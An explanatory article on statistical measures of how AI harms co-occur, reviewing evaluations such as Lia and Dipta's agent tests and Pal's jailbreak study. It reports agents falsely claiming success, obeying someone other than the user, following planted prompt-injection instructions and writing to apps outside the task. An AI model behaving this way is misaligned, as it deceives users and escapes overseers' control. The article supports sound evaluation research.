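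Financial analysts do score correlation forecasts, by comparing them with whole batches of data. *corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026) describes software that checks a forecast against the correlations computed from a later window of time, rather than against a single day's result. In one demonstration, the true correlation between four simulated assets drifts between about 0.15 and 0.50. A forecast that repeats the correlations of the previous 60 days gets an average penalty of 3.03, while one that shrinks those correlations 30% of the way towards zero gets 3.52.

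An auditor of AI systems could treat batches of runs in the same way, but the figure would depend on what each batch contained. Phi would be close to 0 in large batches of only routine or only pressured runs, and about 0.083 in evenly mixed batches. A score can also use as few as two runs, as *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) showed for the variance.

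### What the scorable figures give up

Every useful elicitable figure must change with the harm rates, even when the harms remain independent. The Jaccard index rises elevenfold, from 0.010 in the routine runs to 0.111 in the pressured runs, although the harms are independent in both groups. P(Y|X) rises from 2% to 20%. A developer who tested a new model on harder prompts than the old one could see both figures rise sharply and might wrongly conclude that one harm had begun to lead to the other.

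Comparing systems by either figure can also mislead. Suppose system A behaves as in the pressured runs and system B as in the full table. System A has the higher conditional rate (20% against 18.4%) and the higher Jaccard index (0.111 against 0.101), yet its harms are independent and system B's are not. Scoring the reported figures for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because they would be accurate for both systems.

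Some decisions need only a conditional or joint rate, not a measure of dependence. An operator who has caught a false claim (X) and is deciding whether to search for unauthorised writes (Y) needs P(Y|X), whatever the reason for its value. If serious damage requires both harms in the same run, the relevant figure is the joint rate. But a claim that one harm makes the other more likely can't be scored from one rate alone, because it compares the conditional rate with the rate in runs without the first harm.

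### When the harm rates are known

Dependence measures become scorable if both harm rates are fixed and known. In that case the only unknown is the joint rate, and covariance, phi, the odds ratio, Yule's Q, lift and kappa all rise with it. An auditor can therefore convert a report of any of them into a joint rate and use squared error. For phi the penalty is

S(r; X, Y) = (pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) − XY)².

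When both rates are 11%, a reported phi of r implies a joint rate of 0.0121 + 0.0979r. A phi of 0 corresponds to 1.21% and a phi of 0.083 to 2.02%, so the two evaluators get the same penalties as they did for their joint rates. Fissler and Hoga prove the counterpart for continuous quantities, which is that copulas are elicitable when all the joint distributions under consideration share the same known separate distributions.

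Mutual information is an exception because it has no sign to show whether the harms coincide more or less often than chance would suggest. When both harm rates are 11%, it is 0.0043 bits at a joint rate of 2.02%, which is above chance, and also at about 0.52%, which is below. A mixture of those two cases has a lower value, so mutual information fails the mixture test even when the harm rates are known. Knowing the direction of the dependence as well would solve the problem. Alternatively, the forecaster could report the joint rate and leave the auditor to calculate the mutual information.

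Some measures can be scored alone when only one of the two rates is known. An evaluator can know p, the rate of X, by controlling X, for example by planting a false claim in exactly half of the transcripts and watching what the system does next. The covariance is then the average of (X − p)Y, which is elicitable. Lift is P(X|Y) divided by p, and the penalty Y(r − X/p)², where r is the reported lift, is strictly consistent for it as long as Y sometimes occurs. Kappa is also elicitable, because it becomes a ratio of expectations whose denominator is always positive.

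Phi, the odds ratio, Yule's Q and mutual information still fail. Suppose X occurs in half of the runs in each of two groups. The rate of Y is 50% with X and 20% without it in one group, and 80% with X and 50% without it in the other. Both groups have an odds ratio of 4 and a phi of 0.31. In an even mixture, the rate of Y is 65% with X and 35% without it, the odds ratio is 3.45 and phi is 0.30. Yule's Q and mutual information are also equal in the two groups and lower in the mixture.

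The known rates must come from the runs being scored, and rates from an earlier test may differ. Suppose an auditor assumes that both rates are 11%, but the new runs are all pressured, and in them the harms are independent and each occurs in 20% of runs. Both harms then occur together in 4% of runs, and the report with the lowest expected penalty is a phi of 0.28. If the new runs are all routine, the best report is −0.12. The true phi is 0 in both cases. Fissler and Hoga give a similar warning about copulas. If the forecasts of the separate distributions are wrong, the true copula may not get the best score.

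## Why do association measures mislead without the harm rates?

Publishing harm rates alongside a dependence figure helps readers interpret the figure as well as score it, because the rates limit the values that several popular measures can take. Suppose that false claims of success (X) occur in 2% of runs and unauthorised writes (Y) in 20%, and that every run with a false claim also contains an unauthorised write. This is the largest overlap possible at those rates, yet phi is only 0.29.

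### The limits on overlap

Two harms can't coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. If their rates add up to more than 100%, they also have to coincide some of the time. The joint rate j therefore lies between two limits set by the harm rates p and q:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q).

Pohle and colleagues call two events perfectly positively dependent when j is at its upper limit, so that the rarer event happens only together with the commoner one, and perfectly negatively dependent when j is at its lower limit. In 10,000 runs with rates of 2% and 20%, perfect positive dependence means that all 200 runs with a false claim are among the 2,000 with an unauthorised write. Phi is then

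(0.02 − 0.02 × 0.2) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.016 / 0.056 = 0.29.

The highest possible phi is the square root of the ratio of the rarer event's odds to the more common event's odds. This follows from a formula in *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019). Here the odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 4, so the maximum is √(4/49), or 2/7. Phi cannot reach 1 because, at these rates, at least 1,800 runs must have an unauthorised write and no false claim.

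Other measures have similar limits. The ranges below follow from the limits on the joint rate.

| Measure | Rates of 2% and 20% | Rates of 11% and 11% | Rates of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.12 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.04 to 0.15 | −0.12 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Jaccard index | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Lift | 0 to 5 | 0 to 9.1 | 0 to 2 |
| Yule's Q | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
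| Odds ratio | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |

Lift has the opposite problem from phi, since it can become very large when both harms are rare. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* warns of the same problem for pairs of rare diseases.

Phi can reach both −1 and 1 only when both rates are 50%. This is a special case of a result about ordinary correlation. According to *Generalised Covariances and Correlations* (Fissler and Pohle, 2026), the correlation between two quantities can reach both −1 and 1 only if their distributions are symmetric and have the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. A yes-or-no harm has a symmetric distribution only when its rate is 50%.

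Rules of thumb make the problem worse. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as small, medium and large, and many researchers apply these thresholds to phi. At rates of 2% and 20%, phi stays below the "medium" threshold even under perfect dependence. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, describe a similar case in data on motorists overtaking a cyclist. The cyclist wore a helmet for 48.8% of the passes, and 4.7% of the passes were unsafe. At those rates, phi cannot exceed 0.23. For studies with two groups of equal size, Olivier and Bell recommend odds ratios of 1.22, 1.86 and 3.00 as thresholds instead.

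Without the harm rates, a reader can't tell what a given phi means. If X occurs in 2% of runs and Y in 20%, a phi of 0.29 means that X never occurs without Y. If each occurs in 11% of runs, the same phi means that 64% of the runs with X do not contain Y.

The harm rates of real AI systems differ enough to change what a given phi means. In Lia and Dipta's test, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B overclaimed far more often than it made boundary-writes, so its phi could be at most 0.11. Claude Fable 5.1 had similar rates for the two failures, so its phi could be as high as 0.94. A phi of 0.11 would be the strongest possible dependence for Qwen but weak dependence for Claude.

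Association measures have the same weakness in tables with more than two categories, such as a table of runs by type of task and type of harm. In *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, Wermuth (2025) tabulates the numbers of Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. About 99% of the Muslims and 95% of the Jews live in Germany, but Cramér's V, the most popular measure for such tables, is only 0.13. V stays low however the minorities are distributed because all three countries are mostly Christian.

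### Smallpox and drug use

The main example in Pohle and colleagues' paper is the 1892–93 smallpox epidemic in Leicester, which the statistician George Udny Yule analysed in 1912.

| | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccinated** | 197 | 2 | 199 |
| **Unvaccinated** | 139 | 19 | 158 |
| **Total** | 336 | 21 | 357 |

About 1% of the vaccinated patients died, compared with 12% of the unvaccinated. Phi between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, which would usually count as a weak relationship. But even if all 21 deaths had been among the unvaccinated, phi would have been only 0.28.

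Cole's coefficient, which an ecologist proposed in 1949, corrects for this. It divides the covariance by the largest covariance that the two rates allow in the same direction:

C = (j − pq) / (min(p, q) − pq) if j ≥ pq,

C = (j − pq) / (pq − max(0, p + q − 1)) if j < pq.

For the smallpox table, Cole's coefficient is 0.0272 / 0.0328, or 0.83. When the dependence is positive, the coefficient equals phi divided by its maximum. Olivier and Bell mention this ratio as an existing proposal, but caution about using it when the two rates are far apart. Fissler and Pohle extend the same correction to quantities of any kind, such as the money lost and the minutes of downtime in a run.

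Yule's Q takes a different route. It multiplies the two diagonal pairs of cells and compares the products:

Q = (197 × 19 − 2 × 139) / (197 × 19 + 2 × 139) = 0.86.

If either of the cells in the second product is empty, Q equals 1, which is exactly the case of perfect positive dependence.

Both of the higher figures are uncertain because only two vaccinated people died. Pohle and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals of 0.59 to 0.96 for Q and 0.44 to 0.96 for Cole's coefficient. The interval for phi is narrower, at 0.16 to 0.30, but only because phi has less room to vary. Phi is still far more popular than Cole's coefficient. An October 2024 Google Scholar search found 34,400 results for "Matthews correlation", another name for phi, and 131 for Cole's coefficient.

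Pohle and colleagues also analysed a 2018 survey of 14,502 American school students, who reported whether they had ever used each of 14 drugs. The rates ranged from 60% for alcohol to 1% for crack, methamphetamine and heroin, with marijuana at 44% and cigarettes at 24%. Use of each drug was positively associated with use of every other. Most values of phi were close to 0, while Q and Cole's coefficient were mostly high.

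Phi was higher for drugs with similar rates of use, such as methamphetamine and heroin, than for drugs with very different rates, such as alcohol and methamphetamine. Much of this difference arises because the rates limit how high phi can be. Based on the rounded rates, phi can reach 1 for methamphetamine and heroin but only about 0.08 for alcohol and methamphetamine. Someone relying on phi might conclude that drinking has almost nothing to do with later use of hard drugs, and Pohle and colleagues warn against dismissing the "gateway" hypothesis in this way.

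High values of Q and Cole's coefficient are not strong evidence for that hypothesis either. Some students may be more inclined to try any drug, which would produce dependence in the pooled data just as a mix of hard and easy prompts does. The estimate for alcohol and methamphetamine also rests on few users, since 1% of the roughly 4,200 students who answered both questions is about 42.

### What phi is good for

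Phi equals 1 only if neither of two events ever happens without the other. Pohle and colleagues therefore see it as a measure of how close two events are to being the same event. That makes it useful for judging classifiers, where the prediction should match the outcome.

Suppose false claims of success occur in 2% of 10,000 runs, and a monitor flags 20% of the runs, including every run with a false claim. Q and Cole's coefficient are both 1 because the monitor misses no false claims, but phi is only 0.29 because 1,800 of the 2,000 flags are false alarms. The low phi is informative here because the developer can change how often the monitor flags runs, so the mismatch between 20% and 2% is a fault in the monitor. A difference between the rates of two harms is not a fault of this kind.

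*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement measures, instead classifies phi as a measure of association. The two classifications are compatible, because phi is 0 when the events are independent, like a measure of association, and 1 when they are identical, like a measure of agreement.

### Two meanings of "proper"

Pohle and colleagues call a dependence measure proper if it meets five criteria:

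1. It lies between −1 and 1.
2. It is 0 if the events are independent, and only then.
3. It is 1 under perfect positive dependence and −1 under perfect negative dependence, and only then.
4. For fixed rates of the two events, it rises whenever the joint rate rises.
5. It stays the same if the events swap places, and changes sign if "the event happens" becomes "the event does not happen" for one of them.

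Phi meets every criterion except the third. Q and Cole's coefficient meet all five, and the odds ratio meets all five when they are adapted to its scale, where 1 means independence.

These criteria are unrelated to proper scoring rules, which are penalties rather than summaries. Q meets all five criteria, but the second is why it cannot be scored alone unless both harm rates are known.

*Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (Böttcher, 2020) uses "proper" in a third sense, for a measure that is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Ordinary correlation is not proper in this sense because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. But for two yes-or-no events, zero correlation does imply independence, so phi is proper in Böttcher's sense, though not in Pohle and colleagues'.

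### Proper measures need the rates too

The harm rates are still needed when a proper measure replaces phi. When two pairs of harms have the same rates, all proper measures rank the pairs by their joint rates, because of the fourth criterion. When the rates differ, the measures can disagree. In the earlier table of 10,000 runs, where both harms have rates of 11%, Cole's coefficient is 0.083 and Q is 0.33. For two harms that each occur in half of all runs and occur together in 28% of them, Cole's coefficient is higher, at 0.12, but Q is lower, at 0.24. Neither ranking is wrong, and Böttcher argues that "strength of dependence" is not well defined in general.

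Proper measures can give quite different impressions of how strong an association is, even for a single table. For the smallpox data, Pohle and colleagues also calculated Yule's Y (0.57) and the tetrachoric correlation (0.61), which are both well below Q and Cole's coefficient.

Multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant can change Cole's coefficient, but not Q or the odds ratio. This matters when evaluators check some kinds of runs at a higher rate than others. Suppose an evaluator with a limited budget checks all 1,100 runs with a false claim of success but only a random tenth of the other 8,900. Apart from sampling error, Q remains 0.33, while phi rises from 0.083 to 0.12 and Cole's coefficient from 0.083 to 0.31. However, for fixed harm rates and a given direction of dependence, Cole's coefficient rises in proportion to the covariance, so a value of 0.5 means that the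 harms are halfway between independence and the maximum overlap. Q has no such simple interpretation. Pohle and colleagues do not take a firm position on which property matters more.

Neither the odds ratio nor Q alone is enough to tell how often two harms will occur together. If each harm has a rate of 1%, an odds ratio of 2 (a Q of 0.33) corresponds to a joint rate of about 0.02%, almost twice the rate expected by chance. If each has a rate of 50%, the same odds ratio corresponds to a joint rate of about 29%, only 1.17 times the rate expected by chance. A reader who also has the two harm rates can calculate the joint rate from either measure.

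## What do published AI evaluations report about harms occurring together?

Recent AI evaluations usually report how often each harm occurs but not how often harms occur together, even when the evaluators checked every run for several harms. Readers cannot work out the overlap from the separate rates.

Six sources show the range of practice, and they differ most in what they count as one data point. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) correlates the average scores of 24 language models on 37 behaviours. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with six models and three languages. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) gives the replies of 12 models two labels that can overlap. Lia and Dipta check every run for several failures. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues,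 2025) labels texts rather than the behaviour of AI systems, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reports of real incidents.

| Source | One data point | Figure on co-occurrence | Separate rates published? | Joint counts published? | Scorable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | A model (24) | Mean correlation of 0.54 | Yes, as average scores | No, and none exist | No |
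| Anyanwu and colleagues | A model (6 per language) | Correlations such as −0.97 | Yes | No | No |
| Pal | A reply (about 400 per model) | Overlap of at least 1.9% in one model | Yes | No | No, it is only a lower limit |
| Lia and Dipta | A set of matched runs | 18.9% of failures appear only when hazards are combined | Yes | Only for a few outcomes | Yes, but it does not measure dependence |
| Chua and colleagues | A text (1,341) | Counts for pairs of labels | Yes | Yes, in a chart | Yes, as joint rates |
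| MIT AI Risk Repository | A reported incident | Number of incidents with several serious harms | No, only counts | Countable from the incident list | Only as a claim about reports |

### Correlations between models

Petrova and Burden assembled 904 test conversations in which the model has to give something up to behave well. In one, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer, and responds to each objection by citing a more impressive credential. That conversation tests only for sycophancy. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (exactly the failure being tested for) to 5 (exemplary). A model's score for each behaviour was its average over about 24 conversations.

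Of the 666 correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% are positive, and the mean is 0.54. Petrova and Burden also ran a principal component analysis, which summarises many sets of scores with a few weighted averages. The first average accounts for 60.2% of the variation between models and the second for 7.8%. They compare the first to the general factor in intelligence research, since models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on the others.

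They acknowledge that 24 models are too few for the standard checks on 37 behaviours and that the structure may not be stable, but they argue that several indicators agree. Some of these indicators are close to being the same number. With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of r, the first component must account for at least

(1 + 36r) / 37

of the variation, which is 55% when r is 0.54. Another indicator is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of test items ranks the same subjects. For standardised scores it equals

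37r / (1 + 36r),

or about 0.98, and the reported value is 0.978. A high mean correlation makes both figures high automatically, so their agreement adds little. Repeating the study on other models, which Petrova and Burden recommend, would be a real test.

These figures also do not show that failures occur in the same run. No conversation was scored for two behaviours, so the data contain no joint rate. Even a strong correlation between models may imply little about single runs, as the published pass rates illustrate. Overall failure rates range from 10.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 57.2% for Mistral Large 3. If two behaviours both failed at each model's overall rate, independently within each model, the correlation between models would be 1. But if equal numbers of runs from all 24 models were pooled, the correlation between the two failures across runs (phi) would be only 0.07.

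A simpler explanation for the general factor is that some models are more capable than others. Petrova and Burden tested this on the 19 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index had a correlation of 0.72 with the general factor, so capability accounts for about 52% of the factor's variation. With so few models, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. The remaining variation may not reflect a single trait either. Petrova and Burden point out that developers may train against many failures at once. Models from the same developer also tend to score alike. Anthropic's three models are all in the top four, and Mistral's three are the bottom three.

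Self-preservation is the only behaviour that correlates negatively with the general factor, and its correlations with other behaviours go as low as −0.26. Under Petrova and Burden's scoring rubric, a high self-preservation score means the model supports human control, so a negative correlation would imply that models with better general alignment show more self-preservation. Petrova and Burden infer the opposite. The evidence is weak for either conclusion, because a correlation of −0.26 among 24 models is compatible with a true correlation of zero, especially when it is the lowest of the 666 measured.

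An auditor could recompute the mean correlation on 24 new models, but no scoring function could rank competing values of it one model at a time. Petrova and Burden also suggest that a model's general score might predict how it behaves in untested areas. This is easier to test because it would be a forecast of an average score, which squared error could rank against other forecasts.

### Labels for each response, correlations for each model

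Anyanwu and colleagues had the data to calculate a joint rate but did not publish one. They gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language judged a sample of 2,160 responses, labeling whether each was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the prompt. They also confirmed which responses were refusals. The published results are the share of responses with each label, by model and language, and the correlations between those shares across the six models.

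The correlation between the refusal rate and the rate of harmful responses is −0.84 in English and −0.97 in Pidgin, but only −0.41 in Yoruba. The correlation between comprehension and harmful responses is −0.76 in Pidgin and 0.25 in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that refusal is a less reliable sign of safety in Yoruba, where several models barely understand the prompts.

Six models are too few to establish such differences. The 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.13 for the correlation of −0.76, and from about −0.70 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.25. The correlation of −0.41 depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that refused more than 1% of the Yoruba prompts. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about −0.05.

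The question behind the study is whether some models look safe in Yoruba only because they fail to understand the request. The most useful figure would be the rate of harmful responses among prompts the model understood. This is a conditional rate, so it could be scored alone, but the published rates sometimes don't narrow its possible range at all. For example, Llama 3.1 8B understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful responses to 11%, so at least 3% of its responses were harmful even though it had not understood the prompt. Among the prompts it did understand, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

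The limits on overlap also reveal an inconsistency. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English prompts and gave helpful responses to 48%. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of its responses must have been counted as both refusals and helpful responses. But the annotation rules required a helpfulness score of zero whenever a model refused. A table of joint counts would have shown the problem directly.

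### A correlation that probably reverses within a model

Pal put 400 harmful requests into published jailbreak templates (texts designed to get round a model's safety training) and sent them to each of 12 models. An automated judge counted a reply as a successful attack if the model did what the request asked. Pal separately recorded incoherent replies, meaning those that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

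The correlation between the two rates across the 12 models, calculated from Pal's results, is 0.95. The smallest models are the easiest to attack and the most often incoherent. Within a single model, the correlation is probably negative, because a reply that clearly complies is by definition not incoherent.

The published rates don't show whether successful attacks and incoherent replies tend to occur together. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of replies, and 31.1% were incoherent. These add up to 101.9%, so Pal concludes that at least 1.9% of replies were both, perhaps because the judge counted confused replies with harmful fragments as successes. The overlap could be as high as 31.1%, and would be 22.0% if the two were independent. Phi, the correlation between the two, could therefore be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.43.

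Even the lower limit is doubtful. Pal notes that the interval reported for the 31.1% matches a sample of about 370 replies, not 400. If so, 31.1% represents about 115 replies, or 29% of 400, and the two rates no longer add up to more than 100%.

The missing count affects the ranking of models. As a stress test, Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the successful attacks. This assumes that the overlap is as large as possible and that the judge was wrong about every reply in it. Qwen2.5-0.5B then drops from the most vulnerable model to the third most vulnerable, but the large gap between most small models and the large ones remains.

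### Several failures in the same run

The test by Lia and Dipta comes much closer to providing the evidence needed for a dependence claim, because a program checks each run for several failures. They planted four everyday hazards in the simulated apps: authority, where someone other than the user asks for a change to the task; injection, where a record the agent reads contains a planted instruction; boundary, where a request requires an app outside the task; and fault, where an error message leaves it unclear whether a change went through. Each of 618 tasks has a clean version, a version for each hazard that fits it, and a version with all of them. The 16 models made 202,290 runs in total.

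The table gives the percentage of runs with each failure, averaged over the models. Collateral means an irreversible effect outside the scope of the task. The program checks for the last three failures only when the matching hazard is present, so their other entries are zero. A seventh failure, stopping without reporting back, never exceeds 0.5%.

| Failure | No hazard | Authority | Injection | Boundary | Fault | All hazards |
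|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | 27.4 | 59.3 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 61.4 |
| Collateral | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 25.2 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Boundary-write | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 0.9 | 17.9 |
| Authority-break (obeying someone else over the user) | 0 | 43.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.5 |
| Injection-followed | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Fault-mishandled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.7 | 48.9 |

Lia and Dipta also publish these rates for each model with all hazards present, but no table showing how often the seven failures occur together. The rates still limit the possible overlap, and when two of them add up to more than 100%, some runs must contain both failures. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B overclaimed in 82.7% of runs and mishandled the fault in 62.5%, so both failures occurred in at least 45.2% of its runs and at most 62.5%. For Claude Fable 5.1, with rates of 35.9% and 10.7%, the range is 0% to 10.7%. Averaged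 over all 16 models, the joint rate is between 21.6% and 48.0%. A program can regrade the stored runs without running any agent again, so finding the exact figure would take little work.

One published breakdown comes close to a joint count. It covers 25,163 runs that had only the authority hazard and in which the agent read the other person's message. The agent obeyed the message and reported success in 53.1% of these runs, and obeyed it but reported failure in 0.1%. So when the agent obeyed the wrong person, it almost always told the user that it had succeeded.

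An agent that obeys the message usually fails the user's task, so most of these reports are also overclaims. If nearly all of them are overclaims, the table implies that agents overclaimed in almost every run with an authority-break but in only about 29% of runs without one. That would be close to the strongest dependence possible given the two rates.

This dependence is strong largely because of how the two failures are defined. An overclaim usually consists of a failed task and a report of success, and agents report success almost regardless of the outcome. Even with no hazards present, they claimed success in 81% of the runs they failed. Almost any harm that makes the task fail therefore tends to come with an overclaim. The dependence matters to users, who can't rely on the report, but it is not evidence that obeying the wrong person makes an agent more deceptive.

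Collateral and boundary-write failures probably overlap for a similar reason. The boundary hazard alone raises both rates from almost nothing to about 25%. Of the writes to apps outside the task, 97.1% send or create something, most often an email or text to the person who made the request. One such message can count as both failures. With all hazards present, the correlation between the two failure rates across the 16 models is 0.98.

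### Interacting causes and correlated outcomes

In this test, 18.9% of the failures in combined-hazard runs appear in none of the matching single-hazard runs. This figure describes an interaction between causes, in which the effect of one hazard depends on whether the other is present. It sounds more like a co-occurrence result than the test's other figures do, but it does not measure whether the resulting failures are correlated.

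An interaction between causes and a correlation between outcomes can each occur without the other. In the password task described earlier, an agent might ignore the friend's request to text the password when nothing else is wrong, but comply when it is also struggling with a failed password change. The two causes would then interact, even if the run contained only one failure. The friend's request alone can also cause a single text message that counts as both collateral and boundary-write, which correlates the two outcomes with only one hazard present.

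To find interactions, Lia and Dipta matched each combined-hazard run with one run under each single hazard, on the same task and with the same attempt number. They attributed a failure to a particular hazard if it appeared under only that one, which was the case for 60.0% of failures. Another 21.1% appeared under more than one hazard. Some of these may not need any hazard, because the matching doesn't use the clean run and agents often overclaim in clean runs too.

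Lia and Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound. Some of the failures it counts could be due to chance rather than to hazards interacting. If an agent obeys the wrong person in half of its attempts at a task, whether or not other hazards are present, the hazards don't interact, but half of the failures in its combined-hazard runs would still have no counterpart in the matching single-hazard run. Thirteen of the models attempted every version four times, so a stricter count could include only failures that were absent from all four single-hazard attempts. In this example, the stricter count would wrongly classify only about 6% of the failures as interactions.

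An auditor can score the 18.9% figure against new data because it is a ratio of two expected values, like the number of unauthorised writes per hour. A good score would show that the forecaster had accurately predicted the share of unmatched failures, but it wouldn't measure how often two failures occur in the same run.

The figure also leaves out interactions that prevent failures. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of the clean tasks, 45.6% with only the authority hazard and 56.0% with all the hazards. If no hazard prevented failures caused by another, the pass rate with all of them could not exceed the lowest single-hazard rate, apart from chance and small differences in which tasks carry each hazard. The other hazards seem to have prevented some of the failures that the authority hazard causes alone. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 astra show the same pattern. Perhaps an agent that notices one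 suspicious message becomes warier of the rest, although Lia and Dipta did not test this.

For all 16 models, the combined pass rate is higher than it would be if the hazards took effect independently. The independent rate is the clean pass rate multiplied by the share of passes that survives each hazard. It averages 21.4%, compared with an actual rate of 31.3%. The paper suggests that different hazards often break the same tasks. That could happen without any interaction if some tasks are more fragile than others, as with the hard and easy prompts.

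### Labels that overlap by definition

Chua and colleagues publish counts for pairs of harm labels, but each data point is a text rather than a run. Their dataset, RabakBench, tests programs that filter harmful text. It contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and their translations into three other languages. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote in six categories of harm, and a text could have several labels.

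The strongest overlap is between physical violence and the more severe level of hate. Chua and colleagues note that this follows from the definitions, because severe hate includes calls for violence against protected groups. Two levels of the same category, such as the two levels of hate, cannot overlap because the labelling instructions allow only the most severe level within each category.

They describe mild hate and self-harm as the "most independent" categories because these seldom appear with others. But a low number of overlaps does not show statistical independence. A rare label will have few overlaps even if it is positively associated with every other label, and two common labels that never coincide are strongly negatively dependent.

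The mix of texts also affects the counts. Of the 1,341 texts, 553 are original comments from local web forums, and 293 come from an automated search for texts that existing filters misjudge. A forecaster could predict the joint rates for new texts collected the same way, and the predictions could be ranked by squared error. The rates would not apply to ordinary forum comments, and even less to text written by AI systems.

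### Incidents that someone chose to report

Incident databases record harm outside the laboratory, which test suites cannot do. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to rate how severe each incident in the AI Incident Database was in 10 categories of harm, such as physical harm and property damage. The number of incidents with at least moderate harm in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

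These figures have no denominator, because nobody records all the occasions on which an AI system caused no harm. Leaving out those occasions is enough to reverse the apparent dependence. The first row of the table below covers the earlier 10,000 runs, in which a false claim of success (X) and an unauthorised write (Y) are positively dependent. The second row keeps only runs with at least one harm. The third assumes, for illustration, that people report half of the runs with both harms but only 5% of those with one.

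| | Both harms | Only X | Only Y | Neither | Phi | Rate of Y given X | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 202 | 898 | 898 | 8,002 | 0.083 | 18.4% | 0.10 |
| Runs with at least one harm | 202 | 898 | 898 | 0 | −0.82 | 18.4% | 0.10 |
| Reported incidents | 101 | 45 | 45 | 0 | −0.31 | 69% | 0.53 |

Removing the harmless runs turns a weak positive correlation into a strong negative one, because every remaining run without X must contain Y. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The conditional rate and the Jaccard index don't change, since neither uses the harmless runs, but selective reporting distorts both and here makes the overlap look several times larger than it is.

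The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that trends in the data are only indicative. Growth in reporting may explain much of the recent rise in incidents with several harms. Petrova and Burden cite a 56% increase in all recorded incidents in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, a doubling of incidents with several harms would mean that their share grew by about 28%, which a change in what people choose to report could produce. A forecast of next year's reports could still be scored, but a forecaster might score well by understanding journalists and volunteers as much as by understanding AI systems.

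## Can harm rates and dependence be scored as one joint forecast?

An auditor can score a forecaster's phi together with both harm rates, although no score works for phi alone. These three numbers determine the whole two-by-two table, and each run falls in exactly one of its four cells, so the auditor can score the table against one run at a time.

### From three numbers to four cells

Suppose a forecaster reports harm rates p and q and a correlation φ. The joint rate is then

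j = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

and the other three cells follow by subtraction: p − j for X only, q − j for Y only, and 1 − p − q + j for neither.

The calculation also works backwards, since adding cells gives the two rates, and the rates and the joint rate give phi. Each table therefore matches exactly one set of three numbers, as long as neither rate is 0% or 100%. Because a strictly proper scoring rule exists for the table, the two rates and phi are jointly elicitable by Osband's revelation principle. The odds ratio, Yule's Q or Cole's coefficient could replace phi, but mutual information could not, because it doesn't distinguish positive from negative dependence. Fissler and Hoga prove a similar result for continuous quantities, where any strictly proper scoring rule can be used to evaluate a copula reported together with the separate distributions.

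Some reports combine harm rates and a phi value that no two-by-two table can produce. If two harms have rates of 2% and 20%, for example, phi cannot exceed 0.29, so an auditor should reject a report of 0.5 before scoring it.

The remedy also works for more than two harms. A full table for the seven failures that Lia and Dipta checked would have 128 cells, but a forecaster interested only in pairs could report seven harm rates and 21 joint rates. Each of the 28 numbers is an average, so the sum of their squared errors is strictly consistent for all of them together.

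### Two scores for the whole table

The Brier score for a table adds up the squared errors of the four cells, where the outcome is 1 for the cell that occurred and 0 for the others. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the cell that occurred. Both are strictly proper. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier introduced his score in 1950 to stop forecasters from improving their scores dishonestly.

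Consider again the two evaluators who agree on harm rates of 11% but disagree about the overlap. On 10,000 new runs that repeat the table, their average penalties are:

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of 11%, phi of 0 | 0.3434 | 0.6930 |
| Rates of 11%, phi of 0.083 | 0.3431 | 0.6900 |

The second evaluator does better on both. The gap in the logarithmic score is 0.0030 nats, which equals the mutual information between the harms (0.0043 bits).

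These gaps are only 0.4% of the total for the logarithmic score and less than 0.1% for the Brier score, but their size relative to chance variation matters more. If the runs are independent, the gap is 3.6 times its standard error for the logarithmic score and 2.1 times for the Brier score. The logarithmic score does better here because it responds to ratios, and the first evaluator's joint rate is too low by 40%. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a forecaster who says two harms never coincide gets an infinite penalty the first time they do.

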